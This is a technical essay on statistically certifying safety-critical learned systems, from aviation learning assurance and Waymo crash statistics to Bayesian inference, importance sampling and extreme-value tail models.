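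The standard is late. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) cites a draft that was in open consultation in 2025, and the group planned to publish the final text in mid-2026. By June 2026, the planned date had moved to the end of the year, according to workshop slides in *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) from ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems. EASA had already worried that the standard would come too late to support its rules under the AI Act.

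The FAA has a more basic objection, which is that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished model.

### Does learning assurance promise too much?

The FAA's objection resembles Littlewood and Strigini's complaint that DO-178B substitutes careful work for a measured failure rate. Learning assurance could have the same problem. A project with 3,000 representative hours and no failures can support a failure rate of 10⁻³ per hour. If the failure condition is major, the target is a hundred times lower, and without further evidence the project has to rely on confidence in its process for the remaining factor of 100.

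Defenders of that confidence can at least point to decades of airline service for conventional software, but learned components have no comparable record. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals only by the end of that year. Christensen and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that no single method is sufficient at every level of criticality, and that formal verification, run-time monitoring and limits on the architecture each meet only some of the certification objectives.

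Supporters of learning assurance can fairly reply that it includes measurement. Its definition requires the component to reach a specified level of performance and to generalise, and applicants have to test the component on independent data. DO-178C has no equivalent requirements.

Statistics can't replace process evidence. Calibration samples alone can't establish that they are exchangeable with the cases in service. Someone has to check where the images came from, whether the labels are right, and whether any test images leaked into the training set. The FAA's approach also depends on these checks, since an expected error measured on unrepresentative data is not a reliable estimate of the error in service.

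Both replies are sound, but they justify the development process only as support for a measured failure rate. Neither shows how good development work could turn a measured rate of 10⁻³ into 10⁻⁵. Applicants can answer the objection only with more samples or with a fallback whose independence they can justify from its design.

### Does the cap keep out useful systems?

Other critics say regulators are too cautious. EASA accepts that some AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods can't. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035. Bezzecchi and colleagues are more worried about the differences between the agencies, which could force manufacturers to certify products twice and make some beneficial systems too expensive.

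Strict targets can exclude a system that would prevent more accidents than it causes. Suppose a certain kind of accident happens once in ten million flight hours, and a learned warning system would prevent half of these accidents. If its errors caused a different kind of accident at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, it would prevent five accidents for every one it caused. But that rate is ten times the catastrophic target, so the rules would not allow the system on the aircraft.

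The proposed credit for a net safety benefit addresses cases like this one, although as described it wouldn't apply to the most catastrophic conditions. Developers would still have to show at 95% confidence that the system causes fewer accidents than it prevents. This requires a rate below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which takes 60 million hours without an accident caused by the system. That is a fiftieth of the hours needed for 10⁻⁹, but the hundred aircraft would still take 200 years to fly them. The developers would also have to show that the system prevents half the accidents.

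The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits on AI. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses and that AI should meet the same standards as any other system. It also opposes giving AI even limited operational authority.

EASA has told its critics that the cap is temporary. But experience at the lower levels will support only modest claims about the higher ones. Ten years of flawless service by a hundred aircraft would give three million hours, enough to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is ten times the target for a hazardous condition. Those hours would also come from networks that do other jobs. Regulators could learn from them whether learning assurance catches the mistakes it is meant to catch, and that might be a good reason to relax the cap for level B. Any particular network at that level would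 still need evidence from other sources.

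## Self-driving fleets: what road miles can show

Driverless taxis have far more operating experience than any neural network in aviation. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is about 11 million hours, more than three times what a hundred aircraft would fly in ten years. Driverless cars are also usually compared with human drivers, who crash far more often than airliners, so the relevant failure rates are higher and easier to measure.

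### 275 million miles without a death

In 2013, Americans drove about three trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are no worse. Both worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. By the zero-failure formula, 95% confidence takes

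ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same cars could match the human injury rate in nine weeks, provided they injured nobody.

Showing that the cars are slightly better than people takes much longer. Let H be the human death rate per mile and λ the lower rate of the cars. In n miles, the cars cause λn deaths on average, with a standard deviation of √(λn). At 95% confidence, the gap between Hn and λn has to be at least 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

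n ≥ λ × (1.645 / (H − λ))²

For cars that are 20% safer than human drivers, this comes to about 5 billion miles and 43 deaths. The hundred cars would need more than two centuries to drive that far, and they would then have only about a 50% chance of passing, because random variation puts the observed death rate above the true one about half the time.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone can't show that self-driving cars are safe before they go on sale. Waymo has since collected most of its miles by carrying passengers.

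### Injury crashes

American companies have to report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. On its safety data page, Waymo compares its reports with police records of crashes by human drivers in five metropolitan areas, leaving out freeways. It weights the human crash rates towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also allows for the 32% that people don't report to the police.

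The table gives the crash counts implied by Waymo's published rates and reductions. The intervals come from the Poisson distribution and don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
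| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

Three crashes are enough to show a reduction in the last row because human drivers would have had many more. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports, which it can't always get in time. Even if three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 90%.

Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal with data from 56.7 million miles. In its summary of that study, Waymo reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections. With nearly five times as many miles, the reductions are 93% and 96%.

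*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The researchers read the crash reports and counted the crashes for which a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers (interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent (68% to 89%).

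They judged a Waymo car to be the main contributor to five of the 64 crashes and possibly to another five. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 more recent crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and also found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

Other companies don't publish comparable mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 such crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in 2023, but couldn't calculate a rate. Waymo's record therefore supports a claim about Waymo, but public data can't show whether the same is true of its competitors.

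### Fatal crashes

Public records list three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars through August 2026, although they don't establish that a Waymo caused any of the deaths. In Dallas that month, a car hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Even with no fatal crashes, 271.3 million miles would support a rate of at most 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, just short of RAND's goal.

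A fleet that counts every fatal crash it is involved in should be compared with the rate at which human drivers are involved in fatal crashes, rather than the death rate. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national statistics record one death, but two vehicles were involved. In the data of Teoh and colleagues, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles, about twice RAND's figure.

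At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. The Dallas crash falls outside this mileage, which leaves at most two for Waymo. With two crashes, the upper limit on Waymo's rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, slightly above the human rate. Waymo says that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. The absence of fatal crashes in the IIHS data is even weaker evidence, because human drivers would average only 1.1 in those 50 million miles and would have none about a third of the time.

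This may change soon. Quartz (2026) reported over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. With three fatal crashes, the upper limit would fall below the human rate at about 350 million miles, which the fleet should reach around the end of 2026.

Road miles cannot yet certify Mobileye's original target of 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour. Even with no fatal crashes, 11 million hours of driving would support an upper bound of only about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Certifying the target would take three billion hours without a fatal crash. That is 75 billion miles, or 375 years of driving at 200 million miles a year.

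### When the software changes

As with the operating history of conventional software, RAND's calculation holds only if neither the system nor its use changes. Strigini points out this condition in a mailing-list post quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. But Waymo's total includes many software releases and more than one hardware version. It also includes the work of remote staff, who give the cars information in unusual situations.

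Waymo pools the releases because smaller samples give less precise results. Suppose instead that an assessor counts only the latest release, which has driven 10 million miles. At Waymo's usual rate, it will have had about seven injury crashes. This gives an upper limit of 1.3 per million miles, about a third of the human benchmark of 3.77, so about 18 days of the fleet's driving can show that a new release has a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers.

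For rarer outcomes, 10 million miles aren't enough. Even if a release had no serious-injury crashes, its upper limit would be 0.30 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.21. If it had no deaths, the limit would be 30 per 100 million miles, 27 times RAND's figure for human drivers.

Pooling releases can also hide a bad one. If this release doubled the rate of injury crashes, the fleet's cumulative rate would rise by less than 4%.

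A long record of improvement doesn't solve the problem either. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) discusses forecasts based on disengagements, which occur when a test car hands control to its human supervisor or the supervisor takes over. Some of the same researchers had earlier fitted reliability-growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data and found the forecasts useful for planning.

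They don't accept the forecasts as evidence of safety. Supervisors sometimes intervene unnecessarily and sometimes overlook a danger, and their attention may change as the car improves. The latest update may also break the trend, as the last fix to a conventional program can, and a forecast can't reflect that break until new failures occur.

### When the roads change

In 2026, Waymo's cars had trouble with closed sections of freeway. Between 11 April and 18 May, 13 of them reportedly entered closed or active construction zones around Phoenix and San Francisco, some at freeway speed (AI Incident Database, *Waymo Driver*). *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported a recall in June. In November, after further encounters on Highway 101, California ordered the company to stop driving on the state's freeways (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop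 driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

Waymo's crash comparison did not reveal this problem because it covers only surface streets. Even a comparison that included freeways might have missed it, because driving into a closed work area without hitting anyone does not count as a crash.

Waymo notes that the five areas in the comparison also have no appreciable snowfall. In July 2026, it announced that it was preparing driverless service in Denver, where snow is common. The 271.3 million miles therefore provide almost no direct evidence about winter driving there.

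Early crash rates in a new city are usually based on few miles. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% above the human rate, based on two crashes in about half a million miles. The 95% interval runs from roughly an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it, so the figure was too imprecise to be alarming or reassuring. With 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. A first figure from Denver will also be too imprecise to alarm or reassure.

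### Which human drivers?

Waymo and the IIHS (Teoh and colleagues) estimate similar relative reductions in injury crashes, 82% and 81%, but they use very different crash rates for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS uses 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy districts, while the IIHS uses police-reported crashes across the whole urban area.

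The overall reductions agree because the IIHS also counts fewer of Waymo's crashes. It includes only those that a person would probably have reported, whereas Waymo includes every alleged injury. The harshest comparison, between Waymo's own rate of 0.67 per million miles and the IIHS's overall human rate of 1.49, is unfair to Waymo but still gives a 55% reduction.

The number of crashes avoided depends much more on the benchmark. Waymo says at least 841 people avoided injuries. With the lower human rate, avoided crashes would fall from 841 to about 220.

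Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures. Nearly half of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study involved a Waymo with nobody inside, and those crashes were less likely to injure anyone. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty, and that airbag crashes fell by about the same proportion as injury crashes. This is a good argument against empty cars explaining most of the reduction.

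The human averages also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car can beat them and still drive worse than a careful person. Insurance claims allow a somewhat stricter comparison, with drivers of recent car models. According to Waymo, a study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Crash rates can't settle how much safer than people a car has to be, which is a legal and political question.

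### Conservative Bayesian inference

RAND's calculation leaves out anything engineers know before the first mile. A Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution. Few assessors could justify one, and with few or no failures in the data, the result depends heavily on the prior.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, rather than a full prior. It then uses the prior that fits those beliefs and leads to the least favourable conclusion. Strigini, Zhao, Bishop, Littlewood and others have developed the method over many years. The confidence it produces is a degree of belief that the failure rate is low enough, whereas 95% confidence in RAND's calculation means only that a car worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record.

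Zhao and colleagues apply the method to RAND's problem. Suppose the developers aimed for a car a hundred times safer than human drivers, with a fatality rate g of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. The assessor is 90% confident that they met this goal and wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, with a rate r of at most 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.

The least favourable prior consists of two points:

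- The 90% goes on a rate of exactly g, the worst rate that still meets the goal.
- The other 10% goes on a rate just above r. The car is then slightly worse than people, and clean miles take as long as possible to rule this out.

After 69 million miles without a death, the calculation goes like this:

1. A car at rate g would have such a record with a probability of 99.2%, and 0.9 × 0.992 = 0.893.
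2. A car just above r would have it with a probability of 47.1%, and 0.1 × 0.471 = 0.047.
3. The confidence that the car is at least as safe as people is 0.893 / (0.893 + 0.047) = 95%.

For a prior confidence θ, the number of miles is

n ≈ ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (r − g)

where 19 is the odds that correspond to 95%.

| Prior confidence that the car meets its goal | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
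| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who thinks the developers are as likely as not to have succeeded needs about as many miles as RAND's method requires, and a less confident assessor needs more. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the rate is lower than g, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

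### After a death

With 90% prior confidence, a single death raises the distance the method requires for the car in the example from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. The classical method requires about 435 million.

Zhao and colleagues assume only that the fatality rate can't be below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. The least favourable prior therefore moves the 90% probability from g down to 10⁻¹⁵. A death would be extremely unlikely at that rate, so if one occurs, it is strong evidence against the car having met its goal.

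Raising the lower limit from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹¹, which is better supported, would reduce the requirement to about 710 million miles. If every fatal crash involving the fleet counts, the lower limit should be higher still, because other drivers will sometimes crash into even a perfect car. The goal would also have to be higher, and the calculation would start from different beliefs.

The level of detail in the logs also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by intervening unnecessarily. It shows that if the logs record only that the monitor failed, and not how, even an assessment meant to be cautious can be dangerously optimistic.

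### Carrying evidence over to a new city or release

An assessor can also state how likely it is that a new city or release is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues start with 69 million fatality-free miles in the first city and 90% prior confidence that the car met its goal there. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the car needs about 19 million miles in the second city, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million.

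The last figure is more than the 69 million miles needed in the first city, even though the car now has a record, because the assessor stated a direct belief about meeting the goal only for the first city. For the second, the assessor has only the comparison with the first, and a 20% doubt about that comparison leaves a substantial possibility that the car is dangerous. An assessor with good independent evidence about the second city should include it.

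Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, use a car's winter driving record as evidence about its summer driving in the same city. They assume 80% prior confidence in each season that the car fails in at most one traffic scenario in 10,000, and 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. The target is at most one failure in 1,000 scenarios. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer scenarios. With 200 summer scenarios, the winter record raises confidence that the car meets the target in summer from 84% to 90%. More winter driving would add little because it would not reduce the doubt about whether summer is worse.

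Miles driven before a change can still count as evidence afterward, but they count for much less. In this example, about eight old miles count as much as one new mile, and the change probably made driving easier. If the fleet moved from Phoenix to Denver, there would be less reason to trust the comparison.

### Expanding in small steps

A company can also limit how much it risks on its current evidence, which Bishop and co-authors call "confidence bootstrapping". According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), they argue that companies will inevitably deploy cars step by step on claims that have a non-negligible chance of being wrong, so the method should limit the risk at each step.

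In a simplified calculation, if an assessor is 90% confident that the car will never cause a fatal crash and assumes the worst about the remaining 10%, the chance of an early fatal crash could be as high as 10% before the first mile. After t miles without a fatal crash, the chance of one in the next t miles is at most 2.6%, and in the next t/10 miles at most 0.4%. Under the vague prior that Littlewood and Strigini considered for software, the same record would leave a 50% chance of a fatal crash in the next t miles.

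These figures assume that crashes in different miles are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to an assessor who doubts that assumption. It also notes that self-driving software, unlike a simple protection system, can't be expected to be free of faults, which makes the 90% in this example hard to defend.

### Where the prior confidence could come from

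Zhao and colleagues suggest several sources for the prior confidence, including simulated driving and verifying simple safety subsystems, such as a fallback that brings the car to a stop. Engineers can verify such a subsystem with conventional methods if it contains no learned parts. However, it helps only if something detects the danger in time.

An assessor would base the first estimate on the share of similar past systems, developed and checked in the same way, that turned out to be free of dangerous faults. To show at 95% confidence that this share is at least 90%, the assessor would need 29 earlier systems, all of them successful. For a goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, each of the 29 would need about 27.5 billion fatality-free miles to count as a success. No such record exists. Uber's and Cruise's driverless programmes each shut down after a single notorious crash.

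A claim of 90% confidence that a new car is a hundred times safer than people is therefore mostly engineering judgement. The method correctly combines that judgement with the miles driven, but can't make the judgement more accurate. The prior can have a firm basis when the goal is less ambitious. Zhao and colleagues also consider farm and industrial vehicles, with a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a requirement of one in 1,000. With 90% prior confidence, such a vehicle needs about 830 failure-free miles instead of 3,000, and each of the 29 earlier models could demonstrate that it meets the goal in about 30,000 miles.

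## Simulation and tail models: estimating failures too rare to observe

Simulation can test a car cheaply and safely before it drives on real roads, but in a realistic simulator a one-in-a-billion failure is as rare as it is on the road. Importance sampling addresses this by generating dangerous situations more often than they occur naturally and then correcting the estimate for the difference. Tail extrapolation, which needs no simulator, fits a curve to the largest measured errors and extends it beyond the data. Both methods need far fewer than 1/δ samples because they make assumptions that a distribution-free method doesn't.

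### Sampling danger more often

Suppose a simulated run fails with probability p. After n independent runs, the share of failures estimates p with a relative standard error of √((1 − p)/(np)), or about 1/√(np) when p is small. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100/p runs, in which the expected number of failures is about 100. If p is one in a billion, this requires about 10¹¹ runs.

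Importance sampling draws each situation x from a distribution q in which danger is common, instead of the natural distribution P. A failure then counts only for its weight, w(x) = P(x)/q(x), so if q makes a situation a thousand times as likely, a failure there counts as a thousandth of a failure. With I(x) = 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate and its variance are

p̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ)

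Var(p̂) = (1/n) × (E_q[I(x) w(x)²] − p²)

The estimate is right on average as long as q can produce every situation in which the system fails. It is precise if the failures have similar weights.

In the drone example, suppose that gusts towards the bridge are the only danger, that their strength x follows a standard normal distribution, and that the simulated drone hits the bridge whenever x exceeds 6. The probability of a collision is then 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, so plain sampling needs about 10¹¹ runs to estimate it with a relative error of 10%. If the engineers instead draw the gusts from a normal distribution centred on 6, about half the runs end in a collision. Each collision is weighted by e^(18 − 6x), so a gust of 6 counts as 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ of a collision and a gust of 7 as 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹. By the variance formula, about 690 runs then give the same relative error, roughly 150 million times fewer than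 with plain sampling.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

A gust is a single number, but in traffic many vehicles choose a manoeuvre several times a second. A drive's weight is the product of the ratios for all those choices, and it can vary enormously. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues keep most of the ratios at 1. Their simulated vehicles drive naturally, except that at critical moments the vehicle posing the greatest danger may make a hostile move, such as cutting in. A neural network sets the probability of that move.

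They trained the network by reinforcement learning, with a reward derived from the variance formula. Ordinary training makes little progress on such problems because almost every moment of driving is harmless and the network learns nothing from it. They therefore removed the harmless moments from the training data, which is what "dense" in the title refers to. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of all time steps.

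On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the car under test crashed in 0.32% of runs with the trained traffic, about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic. Estimating its natural crash rate to within 30% took 91,000 runs on average with the trained traffic, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. This 2,100-fold reduction is smaller than the 20,000-fold increase in crashes because the weights vary from run to run.

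Feng and colleagues then tested a real car in virtual traffic, using a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware on a highway track and on Mcity, the University of Michigan's urban test track. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 at Mcity, compared with a calculated 25 million and 21 million in natural traffic. Across all their experiments, the speed-up ranged from about 10³ to 10⁵.

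Several of the same researchers have since developed the method into a proposed independent safety test. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied it to Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the software. From about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, they estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, roughly a thousand times the human rate. At the estimated rate, 33,000 miles of plain simulation would produce about a hundred crashes, so importance sampling is hardly necessary. It is more useful for a car as good as the average human driver, which would need 33 million miles to produce as many crashes.

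This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier one. If 21 million natural tests are needed for a precision of 30%, the crash probability at Mcity in the 2023 study was only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per test. The studies may differ in software version, simulated traffic and test length. Sampling error is far too small to explain the gap, so at least one of those differences must have a large effect.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the first use of two similar search methods on a commercial self-driving truck system, where they found failures that plain simulation had not. Finding them helps the developers fix the system, but a list of failures doesn't show how often they occur.

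### When the sampler misses a failure mode

Suppose the drone also hits the bridge when a gust blows in the opposite direction with a value below −5, because the controller overcorrects. Such gusts have a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so the true collision probability is about 290 times as high as before. The engineers don't know about this failure and still draw their gusts from around +6, so the probability that a run includes a gust below −5 is about 2 × 10⁻²⁸.

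After 690 runs, they will almost certainly get an estimate close to 10⁻⁹ with an apparent error of 10%, and nothing in the data will look wrong. The method is still right on average, but only because one run in 5 × 10²⁷ would find the other failure, and that run would count as at least 7 × 10²⁰ collisions.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that this happens in general for two-sided examples like this one. It also shows the effect in an experiment with a standard adaptive method, which searches for a good sampling distribution automatically. When restricted to a single bell curve, the method found only one of the two failure regions and underestimated the probability by about half, while its apparent relative error was mostly below 5%.

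Feng and colleagues met a related problem during training. When the network learned from traffic it was controlling, crashes became more frequent, as intended, but the resulting estimate of the natural crash rate was too low. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy.

Spreading the samples more widely helps find failures that would otherwise be missed. In *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), a sampler with heavier tails finds one of three failure regions that a light-tailed sampler misses. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to rare outputs of language models, warns that a sampler can produce many more failures and still give a useless estimate if it misses some of the likely ones.

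Engineers who know nothing about a system cannot choose a sampler that is guaranteed to produce its failures more often than plain sampling does. If all possible situations are divided into a billion groups, each with a natural probability of 10⁻⁹, any distribution the engineers choose will produce at least one group with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per run. The failures could all be in that group, and ruling that out takes about as many runs as plain sampling.

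A certificate therefore needs an assumption about where failures can be. Arief and colleagues assume that making a dangerous situation more extreme never makes it safe. If the drone crashes in a certain wind and a certain fog, it must also crash in stronger wind and thicker fog. Their method then works as follows:

1. Run a first batch of simulations and record which ones fail.
2. For every safe run, mark all milder situations as safe too.
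3. Train a neural network to draw a boundary around the possible failures, and adjust it until everything outside the boundary has been marked as safe.
4. Find the most likely situation in each part of the remaining region, and sample around all of them.

The region in step 4 contains every real failure and probably some safe situations, so its probability is an upper bound on the failure probability p. The number of runs needed grows as a power of log(1/p) rather than of 1/p. In an experiment with 30,000 runs, the bound stayed above the true value even for probabilities around 10⁻²⁴.

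The assumption is plausible for a vehicle that cuts in, since a smaller gap and a higher closing speed both make braking harder. It is much less plausible for complex driving software. Liu and colleagues found that Autoware.Universe sometimes got stuck in a roundabout, but only when another vehicle was in one particular position relative to it. Moving that vehicle closer could prevent this. The drone's camera may likewise fail when the sun is just above the horizon but work at noon and at night.

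*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) offers a different safeguard, a guarantee on the estimate that holds for a finite number of runs. Such guarantees usually need an upper limit on the weights. The drone's engineers could cap the weights at ten by drawing a tenth of the gusts from the natural distribution. The error bars would then be valid, but the unknown failure would appear only about once in 35 million runs, so the engineers would lose most of the reduction in runs that importance sampling provides.

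### Extending the tail of the errors

If the engineers have no simulator, they can still look at how quickly large errors become rare. Extreme value theory provides a standard curve for this, the generalised Pareto distribution. For most common distributions, the errors above a high threshold u approximately follow it:

P(error > y) ≈ (k/n) × (1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here k of the n calibration errors exceed u, and σ sets the scale. The shape parameter ξ determines how heavy the tail is. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible error. At zero the tail falls exponentially, and if ξ is positive it falls only as a power of the error. Solving for the radius r that a share δ of all errors exceed gives

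r = u + (σ/ξ) × ((k/(nδ))^ξ − 1)

Suppose 50 of the drone's 1,000 calibration flights had errors above one metre, and the fitted scale is 0.3 metres. The table gives the radius for two miss rates.

| Shape ξ | Radius for δ = 10⁻³ | Radius for δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.0 m | 3.0 m |
| 0 | 2.2 m | 4.2 m |
| 0.1 | 2.4 m | 6.9 m |
| 0.2 | 2.8 m | 12.6 m |
| 0.3 | 3.2 m | 25.7 m |

The shape hardly affects the radius at a miss rate of one in a thousand, which is about the limit of the data, but at one in a million, changing the shape from 0.1 to 0.2 nearly doubles the radius. With only 50 errors above the threshold, a fitted shape of 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.16, so the data can barely distinguish the rows of the table. In a real fit, a larger shape usually comes with a smaller scale, which narrows the range of plausible radii somewhat. If the engineers use 0.1 and the true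 shape is 0.2, the miss rate at their radius of 6.9 metres is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, or 18 times what they intended.

*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) uses this curve to extend conformal prediction to miss rates at which it would otherwise give no finite bound. The method fits the curve to the calibration errors, then uses the upper end of a confidence interval for the quantile instead of the fitted quantile itself. To get a miss rate of δ, it is enough to estimate the error that a share δ/2 of cases exceed, using an interval with a δ/2 chance of being wrong. This guarantee is marginal, and it holds only if the interval is as reliable as its stated confidence level.

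Tests of the method used artificial data, with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration samples and miss rates from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻⁵. The plain fitted quantile was often too low, especially with few samples. The most cautious version of the interval met the target in every setting when the predictions were exact. When the predictions came from a neural network, it fell slightly short only at a miss rate of 10⁻⁵ with the largest calibration set.

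In the hardest case, the method had to use 50 large errors to find a bound that only five in a million errors exceed, with an equally small chance of being wrong. The calculation had numerical problems in up to 85% of repetitions, but none with 10,000 samples. For errors with light tails, the bounds were wider than necessary.

Pasche and colleagues also forecast the flow of the river Aare in Bern one day ahead. They calibrated on ten years of daily data and tested on the next 38. The river exceeded the bounds less often than permitted at every extreme level they tried, down to a miss rate of 10⁻⁴. But at that level they expected only 1.4 exceedances in 38 years. If the days were independent, a bound with twice the permitted miss rate would still have had about a 23% chance of at most one exceedance.

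The artificial data also favoured the method, because they came from smooth textbook distributions for which the Pareto curve is known to work far out in the tail. A learned component can also have rare errors with a separate cause, such as the drone's low-sun failure. If that failure shifts the position estimate by 40 metres on one flight in 100,000, a curve fitted to a thousand ordinary flights may give a radius of seven metres for a miss rate of one in a million. The true miss rate is then at least ten times as high. This is the same problem as the drone's unknown gust, and the fit would look just as good as the importance-sampling estimate did.

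Pasche and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks the finite-sample guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction. It relies instead on assumptions that Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, call mild. They are mild in that most familiar distributions satisfy them in the limit, as the threshold rises towards the largest possible error. But this limiting result doesn't establish whether the 50th largest of 1,000 errors is a high enough threshold.

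### What supports the simulator or the curve?

The obvious way to check a simulator is to compare it with reality. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an example. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%), but its simulator produces only 45 in 2,000 (2.25%) and fails the test for agreement. After the developers improve the simulator, its rate rises to 2.9%. They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and get 2.83%, with a standard error of 0.07 percentage points.

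That precision is misleading if read as precision about the road. The 500 real scenarios are compatible with a near-miss rate anywhere from about 2% to 5.4%, and running the simulator longer does not narrow this range. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that repetition reduces sampling uncertainty but not systematic modelling error.

Human drivers in the Michigan simulator crash 2.93 times per million miles, close to the rate of 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make each simulated driver occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle, and adjust the probabilities of such errors until the crash statistics match. The agreement therefore shows that the adjustment worked, but it isn't independent evidence that the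 simulated drivers make the right mistakes at the right moments. The figure also describes crashes among human drivers, who may behave differently around a driverless car.

The study of Autoware.Universe also bypassed perception and gave the software the true positions of all objects. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between simulation and reality mainly to unrealistic simulation of sensor data and human behaviour. For the drone's camera or a runway detector, the difficulty lies entirely in the sensor data, so a simulator would have to reproduce glare, dirt and snow well enough to cause the same errors in the network as the real conditions do.

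*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) describes two ways to turn simulated results into a bound on real performance. Engineers can assume a maximum gap between the two, or measure it by running the same trials in both. Measuring is safer, but it brings back the original sample size. A real failure requires either a failure in the simulator or a disagreement between simulator and reality, so

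P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(disagreement)

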